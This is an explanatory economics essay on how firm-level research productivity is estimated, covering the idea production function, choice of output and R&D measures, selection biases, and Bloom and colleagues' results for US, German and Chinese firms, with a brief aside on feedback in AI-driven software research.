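# Firm-Level Estimates of Research Productivity and Their Selection Problems

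## What a firm-level estimate of research productivity measures

Research and development (R&D) is the work a firm does to invent new products and make existing ones better or cheaper. Many firms publish what they spend on it, alongside their sales and employment, so economists can ask how much growth a given amount of research has produced. A firm-level estimate of research productivity is an attempt to measure this for a single firm, or on average across thousands. The estimates conflict. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, reported steep declines in almost every case they examined, including within firms, while several later studies of firm data point the other way. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use similar names for different measures.

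### The idea production function

Economists start from an equation known as the idea production function, a rule linking research to progress. Let A be the level of a firm's technology. Let S be its effective researchers, meaning its R&D spending divided by the wage of skilled workers (roughly, the number of such workers the money could have hired). Then:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

The constant α only sets the scale. The exponent λ is the percentage rise in the pace of progress when research effort rises by 1 per cent at a given moment. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast progress gets harder as technology advances. If β is zero, progress never gets harder. Research productivity is then the growth rate of A divided by S.

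Suppose a pump maker spends $15 million a year on R&D and skilled workers cost $150,000 each. Dividing spending by the wage gives 100 effective researchers. If the firm's technology improves by 4 per cent a year, its research productivity is 0.04 percentage points of growth per researcher. Ten years later, the firm spends $40 million and the wage is $200,000, so it has 200 effective researchers. If its research productivity has stayed constant, its technology should now improve by 8 per cent a year.

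In many growth models, the answer is 8 per cent. These models set λ to 1 and β to zero, so growth = α · S, and doubling the research doubles the growth rate. Bloom and colleagues used firm data to test this constant-productivity hypothesis. If the pump maker's technology still improves by 4 per cent a year, its research productivity has halved, to 0.02, and the hypothesis fails for that firm.

In growth theory, the effect of a research subsidy depends on β. Under the hypothesis that β is zero, a subsidy that permanently raises the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. If β is above zero, the same subsidy raises growth only temporarily, because the A^(−β) term shrinks as A rises. The firm then has to keep adding researchers to hold growth steady.

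Bloom and colleagues define one idea as a fixed *percentage* improvement, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. By this definition, an engineer who adds the same absolute amount to a pump's efficiency every year produces fewer ideas each year.

A fall in research productivity also combines the effects of λ and β. If the pump maker had suddenly doubled its research with λ at 0.75, growth would have risen to about 6.7 per cent, but growth per researcher would have fallen from 0.04 to 0.034 even though the problems were no harder. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main calculations. They argue that dividing by wages already gives less talented recruits a smaller weight, that duplication should matter less when research grows gradually, and that there is no consensus on the right value. They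 also repeat the calculations with λ at 0.75 and find smaller declines, but nearly all of the declines remain.

Research productivity can fall steeply even when β is small, and computer chips are the standard example. Bloom and colleagues put the growth of chip density at 35 per cent a year and the fall in research productivity at about 7 per cent a year, which gives a β of 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole US economy, productivity growth of about 1.5 per cent a year and a fall in research productivity of about 5 per cent a year give a β above 3. Research productivity fell faster in chips because research on chips grew so fast, rather than because each advance made the next one much harder.

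### Why economists went to firms

Even without firm data, national totals seem to show that research productivity has fallen. Bloom and colleagues estimate that US research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) has slowed somewhat, so growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41.

But a total can mislead when research is spread over more firms. In *Technological Change and Population Growth*, Peretto (1998) built a model in which a larger population brings more firms into the market, and these entrants spread R&D so thinly that the advantage of having more researchers is cancelled. *Cost reduction, entry, and the interdependence of market structure and economic growth*, also by Peretto, gives one reason why this spreading hurts, which is that each firm loses the economies of scale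 it would get from a bigger research programme of its own.

Suppose an economy has 100 product lines, each with 50 researchers and each improving by 2 per cent a year. It then expands to 200 lines, with the same number of researchers and the same rate of improvement on each. National statistics now show twice as many researchers but the same growth rate, so research productivity appears to have halved, even though 50 researchers still produce a 2 per cent annual improvement on every line.

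*Scale effects in endogenous growth theory* (2006) provides some evidence of this. In its US data for 1964 to 2001, the total number of R&D workers rises but the number per establishment has no long-run trend. An establishment is a single place of business, though, so it is only a rough stand-in for a product line.

Firm data allow a more direct test. If new product lines arrive as new firms, research per firm should stay roughly flat and growth per researcher within a firm should hold steady. Bloom and colleagues instead found that, in Compustat, a database of the accounts of publicly traded firms, effective research per firm rose and research productivity fell by around 10 per cent a year on average.

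How much this weakens Peretto's argument depends on whether each firm is a single product line, and growth theorists disagree about that. In some models, each firm has one line. In others, a firm adds lines as it grows, and the same masking can then occur within the firm, because it can double both its lines and its researchers and still grow at the same percentage rate. A company that began with pumps and now also sells valves and sensors would look as though its research had become less productive. The firm evidence therefore weakens the product-line argument but doesn't fully refute it.

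Perhaps, too, progress on any line of research eventually stops, and long-run growth comes from opening new lines (steam, then electricity, then semiconductors). Bloom and colleagues reply that the national total would then be the right measure, since it counts new lines, and that the assumption of constant research productivity fails badly in the national data. They concede that all the additional researchers might have gone into improving old lines while a fixed number kept inventing new ones at a constant rate. They think this unlikely, because no existing growth model produces that outcome with a growing population.

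### Ratios and elasticities

The pump maker's 0.04 is growth divided by the number of researchers. Economists track this ratio over time to learn how much research it takes to maintain a given pace of progress.

Other studies estimate the output elasticity of R&D, θ, which is the percentage by which output or productivity is higher when a firm's R&D stock, K, is 1 per cent larger. They calculate K by adding up the firm's past R&D spending, depreciating older spending each year, and then estimate θ with a regression. θ is the right measure of what a firm gains from doing somewhat more research than it does now, or than its neighbours do.

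The elasticity θ and the ratio of productivity growth to effective researchers can move in different directions. Suppose θ stays at 0.1, and a firm's R&D stock and its effective researchers both grow by 7 per cent a year. R&D then adds about 0.7 per cent a year to productivity throughout. Over ten years the number of researchers doubles, so growth per researcher halves even though the elasticity is constant.

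Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, ask why managers have not noticed and cut their budgets if research productivity in firms is really falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year. Part of the answer may be that managers judge research by the sales it adds in dollars. Suppose the pump maker began with sales of $100 million, and that sales track its technology. Growth of 4 per cent was worth $4 million, or $40,000 per researcher. After ten years at that rate, sales are $148 million and the same 4 per cent is worth $5.9 million, or about $30,000 for each of twice as many researchers. The ratio has halved, but the added sales per researcher have fallen by only a quarter, because a percentage point of growth is worth more to a larger firm.

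Regressions of this kind usually include year effects, which remove whatever moves all firms together in a given year. If ideas are getting harder to find for everyone because the shared stock of knowledge has grown, the year effects absorb that common difficulty and the elasticity does not change. A rising elasticity alone therefore does not show that ideas are no harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, treat the shared stock as part of the year effects and inspect those effects separately for signs of decline.

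Fort and colleagues also compute both kinds of estimate with patents in place of growth. The ratio, patents per dollar of R&D, rose across US firms between 1977 and 2017. The elasticity of patents to R&D, estimated by following the same firms as their spending changed, rose from 0.26 to 0.48. This elasticity is closer in meaning to λ than θ is, because it relates a flow of new ideas to research effort, while θ relates the *level* of output to everything the firm has spent on R&D so far.

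Elasticity studies also disagree about the trend. For US manufacturing, Ando and colleagues find that θ rose from 0.010 in 1977–1991 to 0.019 in 2008–2018. (Even the higher figure means that a firm with twice the R&D is only about 1.3 per cent more productive.) Lashkari and Pearce (2026) estimate the elasticity of productivity to R&D for both industries and firms and find it larger in the earlier period than over their full sample. Using an elasticity instead of a ratio therefore does not by itself determine whether the estimated trend is up or down.

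### From λ and β to a feedback parameter

In the pump maker's case, research effort grew because managers chose to spend more. Now suppose that research effort grows because technology does, so that S is proportional to A, with c as the constant of proportion:

S = c · A

growth rate of A = α · (c · A)^λ · A^(−β)

growth rate of A = α · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is positive, and each advance makes the next one come faster. If they are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio λ/β is the feedback parameter, r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

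Substituting S = c · A is natural for a laboratory whose AI systems do the research, though it would be odd for a pump maker. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, so research effort rises with the level of the software even without new hardware. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a model of this kind, with computing power for experiments held constant and cognitive labour proportional to the level of software. Whether progress then speeds up or fizzles out depends on the returns to software research, which cannot be derived from theory and must be estimated, preferably from the organisations that do the work. People studying AI therefore want productivity estimates from laboratories, but the estimates so far rest on only a handful of them. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards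 a Singularity?* looks for such evidence across several kinds of software, including computer chess, and finds that frequent measurements of software R&D are uncommon.

In one respect r is easier to estimate than its parts. The pump maker doubled its researchers while A rose by 48 per cent and growth stayed at 4 per cent. For growth to stay put, the boost from S^λ must exactly offset the drag from A^(−β). With λ at 1 this requires a β of about 1.77, and with λ at 0.75 it requires about 1.33. Either way r comes to roughly 0.57. When growth is steady, r is just the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of S, and nobody needs to know λ. (How *sharply* progress speeds up or slows down does depend on the gap between λ and β, so r on its own gives only the direction.)

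This convenience depends on the large assumption that only research effort and the level of A affected the growth rate. Fort and colleagues object that one can always choose a β that matches the data for each period or sector, and that regulation or market structure might have held growth down instead. A β fitted this way includes the effects of any such factors, and so does the resulting r.

In theory, r can also be derived from θ. If A rises in proportion to K^θ and past research never loses its value, the relation rearranges into an idea production function with λ equal to 1 and β equal to 1/θ, which makes r equal to θ. The manufacturing estimates of 0.01 to 0.02 would then put r far below 1. But those regressions leave out most of what a firm learns from other firms' research, so their estimates shouldn't be used as the r of a whole field.

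The threshold of 1 applies to software improving itself on fixed hardware with no outside help. Davidson, Halperin and Houlden model a wider system in which progress in one research sector helps the others and higher output pays for more research. Growth there becomes explosive when these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so software with an r somewhat below 1 could still be part of an acceleration.

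### Four selection problems

The choice of which firms and gains to count can distort any firm-level estimate of research productivity. Failed firms have no later growth, so an average over the survivors can make research look more productive than it was for all the firms that tried it (survivorship bias). The average can also move over the decades because the mix of firms in the data changes, even if nothing changes inside any firm (composition shift). Some of a firm's growth comes from taking sales from rivals, which raises the firm's own figure but adds little or nothing to the total across firms (business stealing). Some of the benefit of a firm's research goes to others who learn from it or copy it, and never appears in that firm's accounts (knowledge spillovers).

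## Choosing measures of a firm's ideas and research

A firm's accounts don't record its ideas, so economists estimating research productivity have to pick a measure that should rise when the firm's technology improves, such as sales or stock market value, and treat that measure's growth as the growth of A. All of these measures also change for reasons unrelated to research.

Take two pump makers, each with 100 effective researchers and $100 million of sales. Over ten years, the first firm's engineers double what its workforce can produce, counting a pump that lasts twice as long as two pumps. The price of pumps, adjusted for quality in the same way, halves, so sales are still $100 million. The second firm's researchers come up with nothing, but an advertising campaign doubles the number of pumps it sells at the old price, and sales reach $200 million. That is growth of about 7.2 per cent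 a year. Measured by sales, research productivity is zero at the first firm and 0.072 percentage points of growth per researcher at the second, when the truth is the other way round. (The first firm would not even appear in the main sample of Bloom and colleagues, who keep only the decades in which a firm's measured output grew.)

### Sales and employment

The case for using sales anyway comes from a family of models that began with Robert Lucas (1978) and Hugo Hopenhayn (1992), in which better firms become bigger firms. Melitz (2003), in *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity*, gives a version that is easy to work through. Each firm makes its own variety of a product. If it cuts its price by 1 per cent, it sells about σ per cent more, where σ is above 1. It needs a fixed number of overhead workers, plus one production worker for every A units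 it makes. With a wage of w, each extra unit costs w/A, and the most profitable price is a constant markup over that cost:

price = σ/(σ−1) · w/A

If rivals stand still, the quantity sold is then proportional to A^σ, and sales revenue to A^(σ−1).

Suppose σ is 4 and a firm becomes 10 per cent more productive. It cuts its price by about 9 per cent and sells 46 per cent more units, so its revenue rises by 33 per cent. It needs only 33 per cent more production workers, because each worker now makes 10 per cent more. The improvement therefore raises sales and employment but leaves revenue per production worker unchanged.

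Bloom and colleagues explain this result through the labour market. Workers move between firms until wages are equal, and wages are usually proportional to revenue per worker, so revenue per worker ends up equal too. In Lucas's model, the better firm keeps hiring until an extra worker adds no more there than elsewhere. In Melitz's model, the price falls as the firm expands. Firms that obtain patents also tend to grow faster afterwards in both sales and employment, which is some direct evidence for the link between ideas and size.

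In the example, though, sales grew about three times as fast as technology. A constant multiple doesn't affect the trend in research productivity, but it changes β and the feedback parameter r. Bloom and colleagues' sales figures, for firms they could follow across three decades, imply a β of 1.1, or an r of about 0.9 with λ at 1. If σ were 4 and rivals had not improved, technology would have grown only a third as fast as sales, and r would be about 0.3. I would therefore be wary of estimating r directly from sales growth.

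A firm's rivals usually improve too. In Melitz's model, a firm's sales depend on A multiplied by the industry's price level, which falls as competitors improve. If every pump maker doubles its productivity, prices halve and no firm's sales change, which is what happened to the first firm. If that firm alone had doubled its productivity, with σ at 4, its sales would have risen eightfold. Sales growth therefore measures a firm's progress relative to its rivals better than it measures the progress of a whole industry.

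Dividing sales by the firm's own quality-adjusted price would correct the first firm's figure, but such prices are rarely available. In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) deflate both sales and market value by an economy-wide price index. When pumps get cheaper relative to everything else, this adjustment counts the fall in price as a fall in output.

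Trade can also raise a firm's sales without a new idea. When a country opens to trade in Melitz's model, the most productive firms start exporting and gain revenue, while firms that sell only at home lose revenue and the weakest close. No surviving firm becomes more productive. A study that measured ideas by sales growth would attribute the exporters' whole gain to their research.

Employment has the advantage of needing no price index. But some ideas save labour. If a firm learns to make pumps with half the staff and buyers don't respond much to a lower price, it will employ fewer people. Employment also falls when a firm contracts out its manufacturing, whatever its researchers have achieved.

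### Revenue per worker and total factor productivity

Revenue per worker does respond to ideas if the firm has overhead staff, because a more productive firm spreads those staff over more sales. Suppose the firm in the example started with 100 overhead workers and 300 production workers. After its 10 per cent improvement, it has about 399 production workers, and revenue per worker across the whole staff is 6.6 per cent higher. A second 10 per cent improvement raises it by only 5.2 per cent, and the gains keep shrinking as overhead workers become a smaller share of the workforce. So even if the firm's technology improved at a constant rate, growth in this measure would slow.

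Total factor productivity (TFP) divides output by all of a firm's inputs, including its capital. It would be close to a direct measure of A if economists could observe physical output, but they usually have only revenue, deflated by a price index for the industry or the economy. What they calculate is then revenue productivity:

revenue productivity = price × physical productivity

Price is the markup multiplied by unit cost, and unit cost falls as physical productivity rises. The lower unit cost offsets the higher physical productivity, so for given wages and other input costs, revenue productivity mostly tracks the markup. If a firm becomes 10 per cent more efficient and passes all of the gain on to customers, its revenue productivity does not change. But if it buys its main competitor and raises prices by 10 per cent, its revenue productivity rises by 10 per cent (before any loss of volume),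 although it has only gained market power.

Revenue productivity is still useful. A firm with a patented design may keep its price up while its costs fall, and the measure then records the part of the gain that the firm keeps. Counting pumps instead of dollars would remove prices from the measure, but it would miss improvements in the pumps' quality. Melitz points out that, in the model, making a better product at the same cost is equivalent to making the same product at a lower cost. A count of pumps per worker would capture only the reduction in cost.

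The choice of measure makes a large difference to the estimated trend. Among firms that Bloom and colleagues followed across three decades, research productivity fell at these average rates:

| Measure of ideas | Firms | Growth of effective researchers, per year | Fall in research productivity, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 319 | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| Sales | 469 | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Market value | 335 | 5.6% | 9.2% |
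| Revenue per worker | 337 | 2.4% | 4.5% |

Research productivity halves in about five years when measured by employment and in about fifteen when measured by revenue per worker. But the rows cover different firms, because each row includes only firms that grew on its measure. Research effort grew much more slowly among the firms in the last row, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap between the sales and revenue-per-worker figures. So the table overstates how much the result depends on the choice of measure, although research productivity falls by all four measures.

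### Market value

A firm's market value is what investors will pay for its expected future profits. It can therefore reflect an idea years before the idea reaches customers, and share prices do move when news of a patent grant arrives. But a dollar of expected profit adds the same amount to market value whether it comes from a new product, business taken from a rival, weaker competition or lower taxes. Growth in market value has a further problem as a measure, because investors have already priced in the success they expect, and a laboratory that delivers exactly that success may add little to the share price when it does so.

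Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2005), in *Market value and patent citations*, estimated how closely market value follows research. They matched US patents to the accounts of 4,864 publicly traded manufacturers for 1976 to 1995. For each firm they calculated Tobin's q, its market value divided by the book value of its assets, and fitted this equation:

log q = year constant + log(1 + γ₁ · R&D/assets + γ₂ · patents/R&D + γ₃ · citations/patents)

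R&D, patents and citations are all measured as stocks that depreciate by 15 per cent a year. A citation is a reference in a later patent to one of the firm's patents. In the three ratios, spending is meant to show how much the firm has committed to research, patents how much the research produced, and citations whether the inventions mattered.

Their preferred estimates cover firms with at least one patent, from 1979 to 1988. Market value was about 0.8 per cent higher for each additional percentage point in the ratio of R&D to assets, about 2 per cent higher for each extra patent per million dollars of R&D, and about 3 per cent higher for each extra citation per patent. Firms with 5 or 6 citations per patent were worth no more than those with fewer. Compared with what their R&D and patents alone would predict, firms with 7 to 10 citations per patent were worth 10 per cent more, those with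 11 to 20 were worth 35 per cent more, and those with more than 20 were worth 54 per cent more.

This is good evidence that investors' valuations contain information about research, but I don't think the coefficients can be read as returns. Hall and colleagues mostly compare different firms without controlling for each firm's permanent characteristics, so a well-run company may have both more R&D and a higher value. Success also leads firms to spend more on research, which Hall and colleagues give as a reason why R&D spending is more closely correlated with market value than patents or citations.

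One of their results shows whose gains market value captures. If each of a firm's patents received one more citation from outside, the firm's value was 4.3 per cent higher, but if the extra citation came from the firm's own later patents, the figure was 10 per cent. A likely reason is that a firm building on its own inventions keeps the follow-on profits, while outside citations partly reflect benefits to competitors. (The extra value of self-citations faded as patent portfolios grew, and was gone at around 1,000 patents.)

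### Patents

Patents come closest to a direct record of invention, and counting them involves neither prices nor advertising. Fort and colleagues therefore use them to examine separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. They acknowledge the old objections that firms keep some inventions secret and that patents differ enormously in value. About a quarter of the patents in Hall and colleagues' data had no citations.

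Firms in different industries also use patents for different purposes. An extra patent per R&D dollar raised market value about three times as much in drugs and medical instruments as on average. In drugs, one patent can protect one product, whereas a computer may depend on patents held by several companies. Computer firms accumulate patents partly to bargain over licences, so a rising count can reflect more bargaining as well as more invention. Where a firm files its patents also matters. Hall, Thoma and Torrisi found in *The Market Value of Patents and R&D* that investors in European firms seemed to value only patents taken out in the United States, whether alone or alongside a European one.

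Weighting patents by citations gives a better measure of their value. Hall and colleagues describe an earlier study of CT scanners in which Trajtenberg found that simple patent counts had no correlation with the estimated benefit to society from better scanners, while citation-weighted counts had a strong one. Citations are still noisy, however. In surveys of inventors, as many as half of all citations seemed to involve no transfer of knowledge.

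Fort and colleagues count only citations from other firms in the first five years after the grant. They exclude self-citations because firms may file clusters of related patents to block competitors. Hall and colleagues found that self-citations were the citations worth most to the firm. Both choices are defensible, since Fort and colleagues aim to measure new ideas and Hall and colleagues aim to measure private value. Fort and colleagues also count "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. With either measure, a patent's quality can't be judged for years, so their quality-adjusted series stop at 2011 even though their patent data run to 2021.

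Fort and colleagues find that firms whose patent stocks grow faster also have faster growth in sales per worker, and that this relationship has not weakened over four decades. It should have weakened if patents had come to contain less real invention, so I find the result fairly reassuring about patents. I find it less reassuring about ideas in general, because Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and be getting scarcer. Sales per worker also has the faults described above.

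Applied to the two pump makers, the measures give these results:

| Measure | First firm: better pumps, lower prices | Second firm: advertising only |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Flat | Double |
| Employment | Flat | Nearly doubles |
| Revenue per worker | Flat | Flat, or slightly up |
| Revenue productivity | Flat | Roughly flat |
| Market value | Roughly flat | Up, if the campaign pays for itself |
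| Patents | Probably up | Flat |
| Quality-adjusted physical productivity | Doubles | Roughly flat |

Only the measures in the last two rows rank the firms correctly, and the last one is rarely available for a whole company. It is sometimes available for a single product, as the number of transistors is for a chip. Bloom and colleagues say the weaknesses of firm-level measures are one reason they studied individual products first.

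### Measuring the research

Firms publish their R&D spending, but many leave the line blank. US accounting practice gives them considerable room to include research costs in general expenses. Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, checked these firms against patent records and found that 10.5 per cent of firms with missing R&D had filed and received patents, 14 times the rate among firms that reported zero. Firms of this kind became more likely to report R&D after a forced change of auditor, which suggests that at least some of the research predated the change. In *Mismeasuring innovation around the world*, non-reporting firms with patents average 23.69 patents a year, nearly as many as the 25.73 for firms that report positive R&D.

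If an economist treats these blanks as zeros, the patents appear to have cost nothing and research looks too productive. If a firm later starts to report, its measured research jumps without a matching jump in ideas, so its productivity seems to fall sharply. Leaving such firms out, as Bloom and colleagues do by requiring positive R&D, avoids both errors but makes the sample less representative. In *Deleting Unreported Innovation*, Koh, Reeb and colleagues (2021) tested six ways of handling the problem. Excluding the firms biased the estimates, and so did entering zeros with a marker for missing data. They recommend multiple imputation, which fills each blank several times with plausible values predicted from other data, then combines the results so that the final estimates reflect the uncertainty about the missing values.

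The next choice is between company accounts and government surveys. Compustat's accounts include research and sales abroad. The US Census surveys cover only domestic activity, but they include private companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign ones. Either source can work if the growth and research figures cover the same territory. If the pump maker moves 40 of its 100 researchers to India and an economist divides its worldwide growth by its US research, research productivity appears to rise by two-thirds. Fort and colleagues exclude patents with no US-based owner for a similar reason.

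The R&D surveys also sample large manufacturers most heavily, so Fort and colleagues built three substitutes for reported R&D from payroll records: wages at a firm's R&D laboratories, wages at all its management and professional establishments, and its total wage bill. The last is very crude, since it includes pay for everyone from engineers to cleaners, but it is available for every firm with a patent. All three measures, like reported R&D, gave a generally flat or rising elasticity of patents to research, so gaps in the surveys probably don't explain that result.

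Spending also differs from headcount. The OECD notes, in discussing Bloom and colleagues' method, that the number of effective researchers differs from the number of actual scientists because some of the R&D budget buys equipment and materials. If the pump maker spends $15 million on a test rig when skilled workers cost $150,000, its effective researchers rise by 100 that year even if it hires no one. A headcount, which the Census surveys collect, would leave out the rig and count a brilliant engineer the same as a mediocre one. I think spending is the better measure of total effort, though a headcount is a useful check when equipment budgets are changing fast. Bloom and colleagues divide spending by the average income of male graduates, while Fort and colleagues deflate it by consumer prices, so research effort grows faster by Fort and colleagues' measure when skilled wages outpace prices.

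Research takes time to produce results. Bloom and colleagues compare a firm's average growth over a decade with its research in the same decade, but for productivity growth in the semiconductor industry, they use R&D from five years earlier. Fort and colleagues date each patent by when its application was filed, because the grant comes 2.6 years later on average and sometimes more than eight.

If results arrive five years after the research, and research effort grows by 7 per cent a year, today's effort is 40 per cent larger than the effort that produced today's results. Dividing today's results by today's effort therefore makes research productivity look 29 per cent too low. If the lag and the growth rate stay constant, the error is the same every year and the trend is unaffected. But if the firm suddenly doubles its research, its measured productivity halves at once and stays down for five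 years, even if the new researchers are as productive as the old.

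## Dividing a firm's growth by its research effort

The simplest estimate of research productivity divides a measure of ideas by a measure of research, then repeats the division for a later decade. Bloom and colleagues did this for publicly traded US firms, and they added a second set of firms from government records in the 2020 *American Economic Review* version of their study. Other researchers have since used the same procedure in other countries and disputed what it measures.

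### The calculation

With sales as the measure of ideas, the calculation has five steps:

1. Take a firm's sales from Compustat, remove economy-wide inflation, and average the yearly growth rates over a decade.
2. Average the firm's effective researchers (R&D spending divided by graduate pay) over the same decade.
3. Divide the first average by the second to get the firm's research productivity for the decade.
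4. Repeat for a later decade, and convert the change into an annual rate.
5. Average across firms, giving more weight to firms with more researchers.

The annual rates are logarithmic: take the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two decades and divide by the number of years. Bloom and colleagues count ten years between neighbouring decades, so a firm followed across three decades has a 20-year change. (The true gap is often a year or two shorter, because their 2000s stop at 2007 and their 2010s run from 2010 to 2015. The published rates are therefore slightly too small.)

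They start with 15,128 firms that reported some R&D after 1980, and apply three rules:

- A firm needs at least three yearly growth figures in a decade for that decade to count.
- Its average growth in the decade must be positive. Bloom and colleagues reason that a firm doesn't shrink because it innovated, and that a negative research productivity makes no sense in their framework.
- It must have both growth and research figures for two consecutive decades. They leave out 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis.

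For sales, this leaves 1,712 firms across two decades, 469 across three and 149 across all four, or about 11, 3 and 1 per cent of the starting number. The rules remove most firms that failed or shrank, so survivorship bias is an obvious worry. They also create a cutoff at zero growth. If a firm's growth drops from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent while its research stays the same, its research productivity falls fiftyfold, but if growth drops to −0.1 per cent, the rules exclude that decade from the data.

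### Splitting the decline in two

Consider a valve maker that grew by 10 per cent a year in the 1980s with 100 effective researchers, and by 5 per cent a year in the 2000s with 380. Its research productivity went from 0.1 percentage points of growth per researcher to about 0.013, a fall by a factor of 7.6. Over 20 years that is:

ln(7.6) / 20 = 10.1 per cent a year

The factor of 7.6 is 3.8 (for the extra researchers) multiplied by 2 (for the halved growth rate). Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, so the annual rate also splits:

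more research: ln(3.8) / 20 = 6.7 points

slower growth: ln(2) / 20 = 3.5 points

If research productivity were constant, having 3.8 times as many researchers would have raised the firm's growth from 10 to 38 per cent a year. The 6.7 points would therefore appear even if the firm had kept growing at 10 per cent.

The 3.5 points are harder to interpret because sales growth slows when useful ideas become scarcer, but also when a market fills up or the economy is weak.

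### Results for listed firms

The same split works approximately for the published averages. Subtracting the growth of research from the fall in research productivity leaves the part due to slower growth. In each cell below, the first number is the annual percentage fall that Bloom and colleagues report, followed by the points due to more research and the points due to slower growth:

| Measure of ideas | Two decades | Three decades | Four decades |
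|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 13.6 = 6.8 + 6.8 | 11.1 = 6.7 + 4.4 | 12.3 = 8.7 + 3.6 |
| Market value | 12.2 = 8.0 + 4.2 | 9.2 = 5.6 + 3.6 | 8.8 = 6.9 + 1.9 |
| Employment | 10.3 = 8.0 + 2.3 | 14.5 = 6.9 + 7.6 | 11.5 = 8.8 + 2.7 |
| Revenue per worker | 7.9 = 6.4 + 1.5 | 4.5 = 2.4 + 2.1 | 4.2 = 3.1 + 1.1 |

Research productivity fell in all twelve samples, by between 4.2 and 14.5 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues put the average at about 9 per cent (a simple average of the twelve figures is 10). If research productivity falls 9 per cent a year, a firm needs about 15 times as many researchers after 30 years to grow at the same rate. On average across the samples, roughly two-thirds of the decline comes from firms doing more research and one-third from their slower growth.

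Research productivity trends vary widely across firms. When growth is measured by sales, research productivity rose at 22 per cent of the firms followed for two decades, 12 per cent of those followed for three, and 15 per cent of those followed for four. In each sample, fewer than 5 per cent of firms had roughly constant research productivity, meaning it changed by less than 1 per cent a year in either direction. Bloom and colleagues conclude that constant research productivity is a poor description of firms.

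The small share of firms near zero is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because sales growth is noisy even over a decade. If bad luck lowers a firm's growth from 6 per cent to 5 per cent over ten years, its research productivity falls by 1.8 per cent a year, which is enough to put it outside the band. The imbalance between falls and rises is more convincing, because noise alone should produce about as many of each, and falls outnumber rises by at least three to one.

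### Changing the rules

Bloom and colleagues reran the three-decade sales calculation with different rules. The last two columns again split the fall by subtraction:

| Change to the method | Firms | Fall, % a year | More research | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 469 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Count any growth below 1% as 1% | 986 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Same, and cap an equal number of the highest growth rates | 986 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
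| Keep only firms whose research rose | 356 | 12.3 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| Drop firms with any decade of negative growth | 367 | 14.4 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Use the median year's growth in each decade | 586 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Give every firm equal weight | 469 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 4.4 |

The second row is the most informative, because it brings back 517 firms that had a bad decade but stayed in business. The overall decline barely changes, but slower growth now accounts for most of it, because these firms expanded their research much less. Using the median year instead of the mean has the opposite effect, cutting the contribution of slower growth to 2.6 points. So a few unusually good or bad years may explain a fair amount of the slowdown in the main sample, although using the median also brings in more firms.

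In the last row, giving every firm equal weight leaves the results unchanged to one decimal place, which is surprising because some firms employ vastly more researchers than others.

The wage measure could also cause error. As more people go to university, the average graduate may become less able, so graduate pay would rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of fixed ability. Dividing by graduate pay would then exaggerate the growth of research. Bloom and colleagues tested this by adding 1 percentage point a year to wage growth, which reduced the fall for sales from 11.1 to 10.1 per cent. Dividing by GDP per person instead gave 10.3 per cent. The 6.7 points due to more research would disappear only if skilled wages had grown that much faster each year than the data show, which isn't plausible.

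### Manufacturers in the census

Compustat leaves out private companies, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with confidential US Census records. They matched manufacturing sales from the censuses of 1982, 1992, 2002 and 2012 to the government's R&D surveys and kept the firms that reported R&D in at least one year of each decade, about 1,300 in all. Firms must answer these surveys by law, and Census staff check the answers of large firms against tax and social security records. Listed companies also have less reason to adjust their R&D figures in these surveys than in their published accounts, where they might want to impress investors.

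In these data, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 7.8 per cent a year when they divided spending by wages to estimate the number of effective researchers, and by 6.0 per cent when they counted scientists and engineers. Sales growth enters both calculations in the same way, so the gap suggests that the number of effective researchers grew about 1.8 points a year faster than the headcount. Firms may have been spending more on equipment for each scientist, or scientists' pay may have risen faster than that of other graduates.

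Most of the 7.8 points comes from slower sales growth, whereas in Compustat the larger part comes from more research. The last interval, 2002 to 2012, includes the Great Recession, and because the sales figures are ten years apart, Bloom and colleagues couldn't exclude 2008 and 2009 as they had with Compustat. The census also counts only domestic sales, so a manufacturer that moved production abroad would appear to slow down regardless of what its researchers achieved. The census data show the same direction of trend as Compustat, but they are weaker evidence that research itself became harder.

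### Germany and China

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the same steps and sample rules to Germany and China. Their German data come from an annual innovation survey that covers 64,902 firms between 1992 and 2017, half of them with 31 employees or fewer. Participation is voluntary, and only 1,121 firms stayed in the survey long enough and met the other rules for the sales calculation. The Chinese data cover 3,947 firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2001 to 2019, of which 516 remained. Few German firms are listed, so Boeing and Hünermund replaced market value with sales of new products and services for Germany.

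| Measure of ideas | Germany: growth of research | Germany: fall in research productivity | China: growth of research | China: fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.8% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 27.3% |
| Employment | 2.8% | 7.0% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Revenue per worker | 1.5% | 2.4% | 21.0% | 23.1% |
| Sales of new products | 4.9% | 3.7% | not used | not used |
| Market value | not used | not used | 21.2% | 29.3% |

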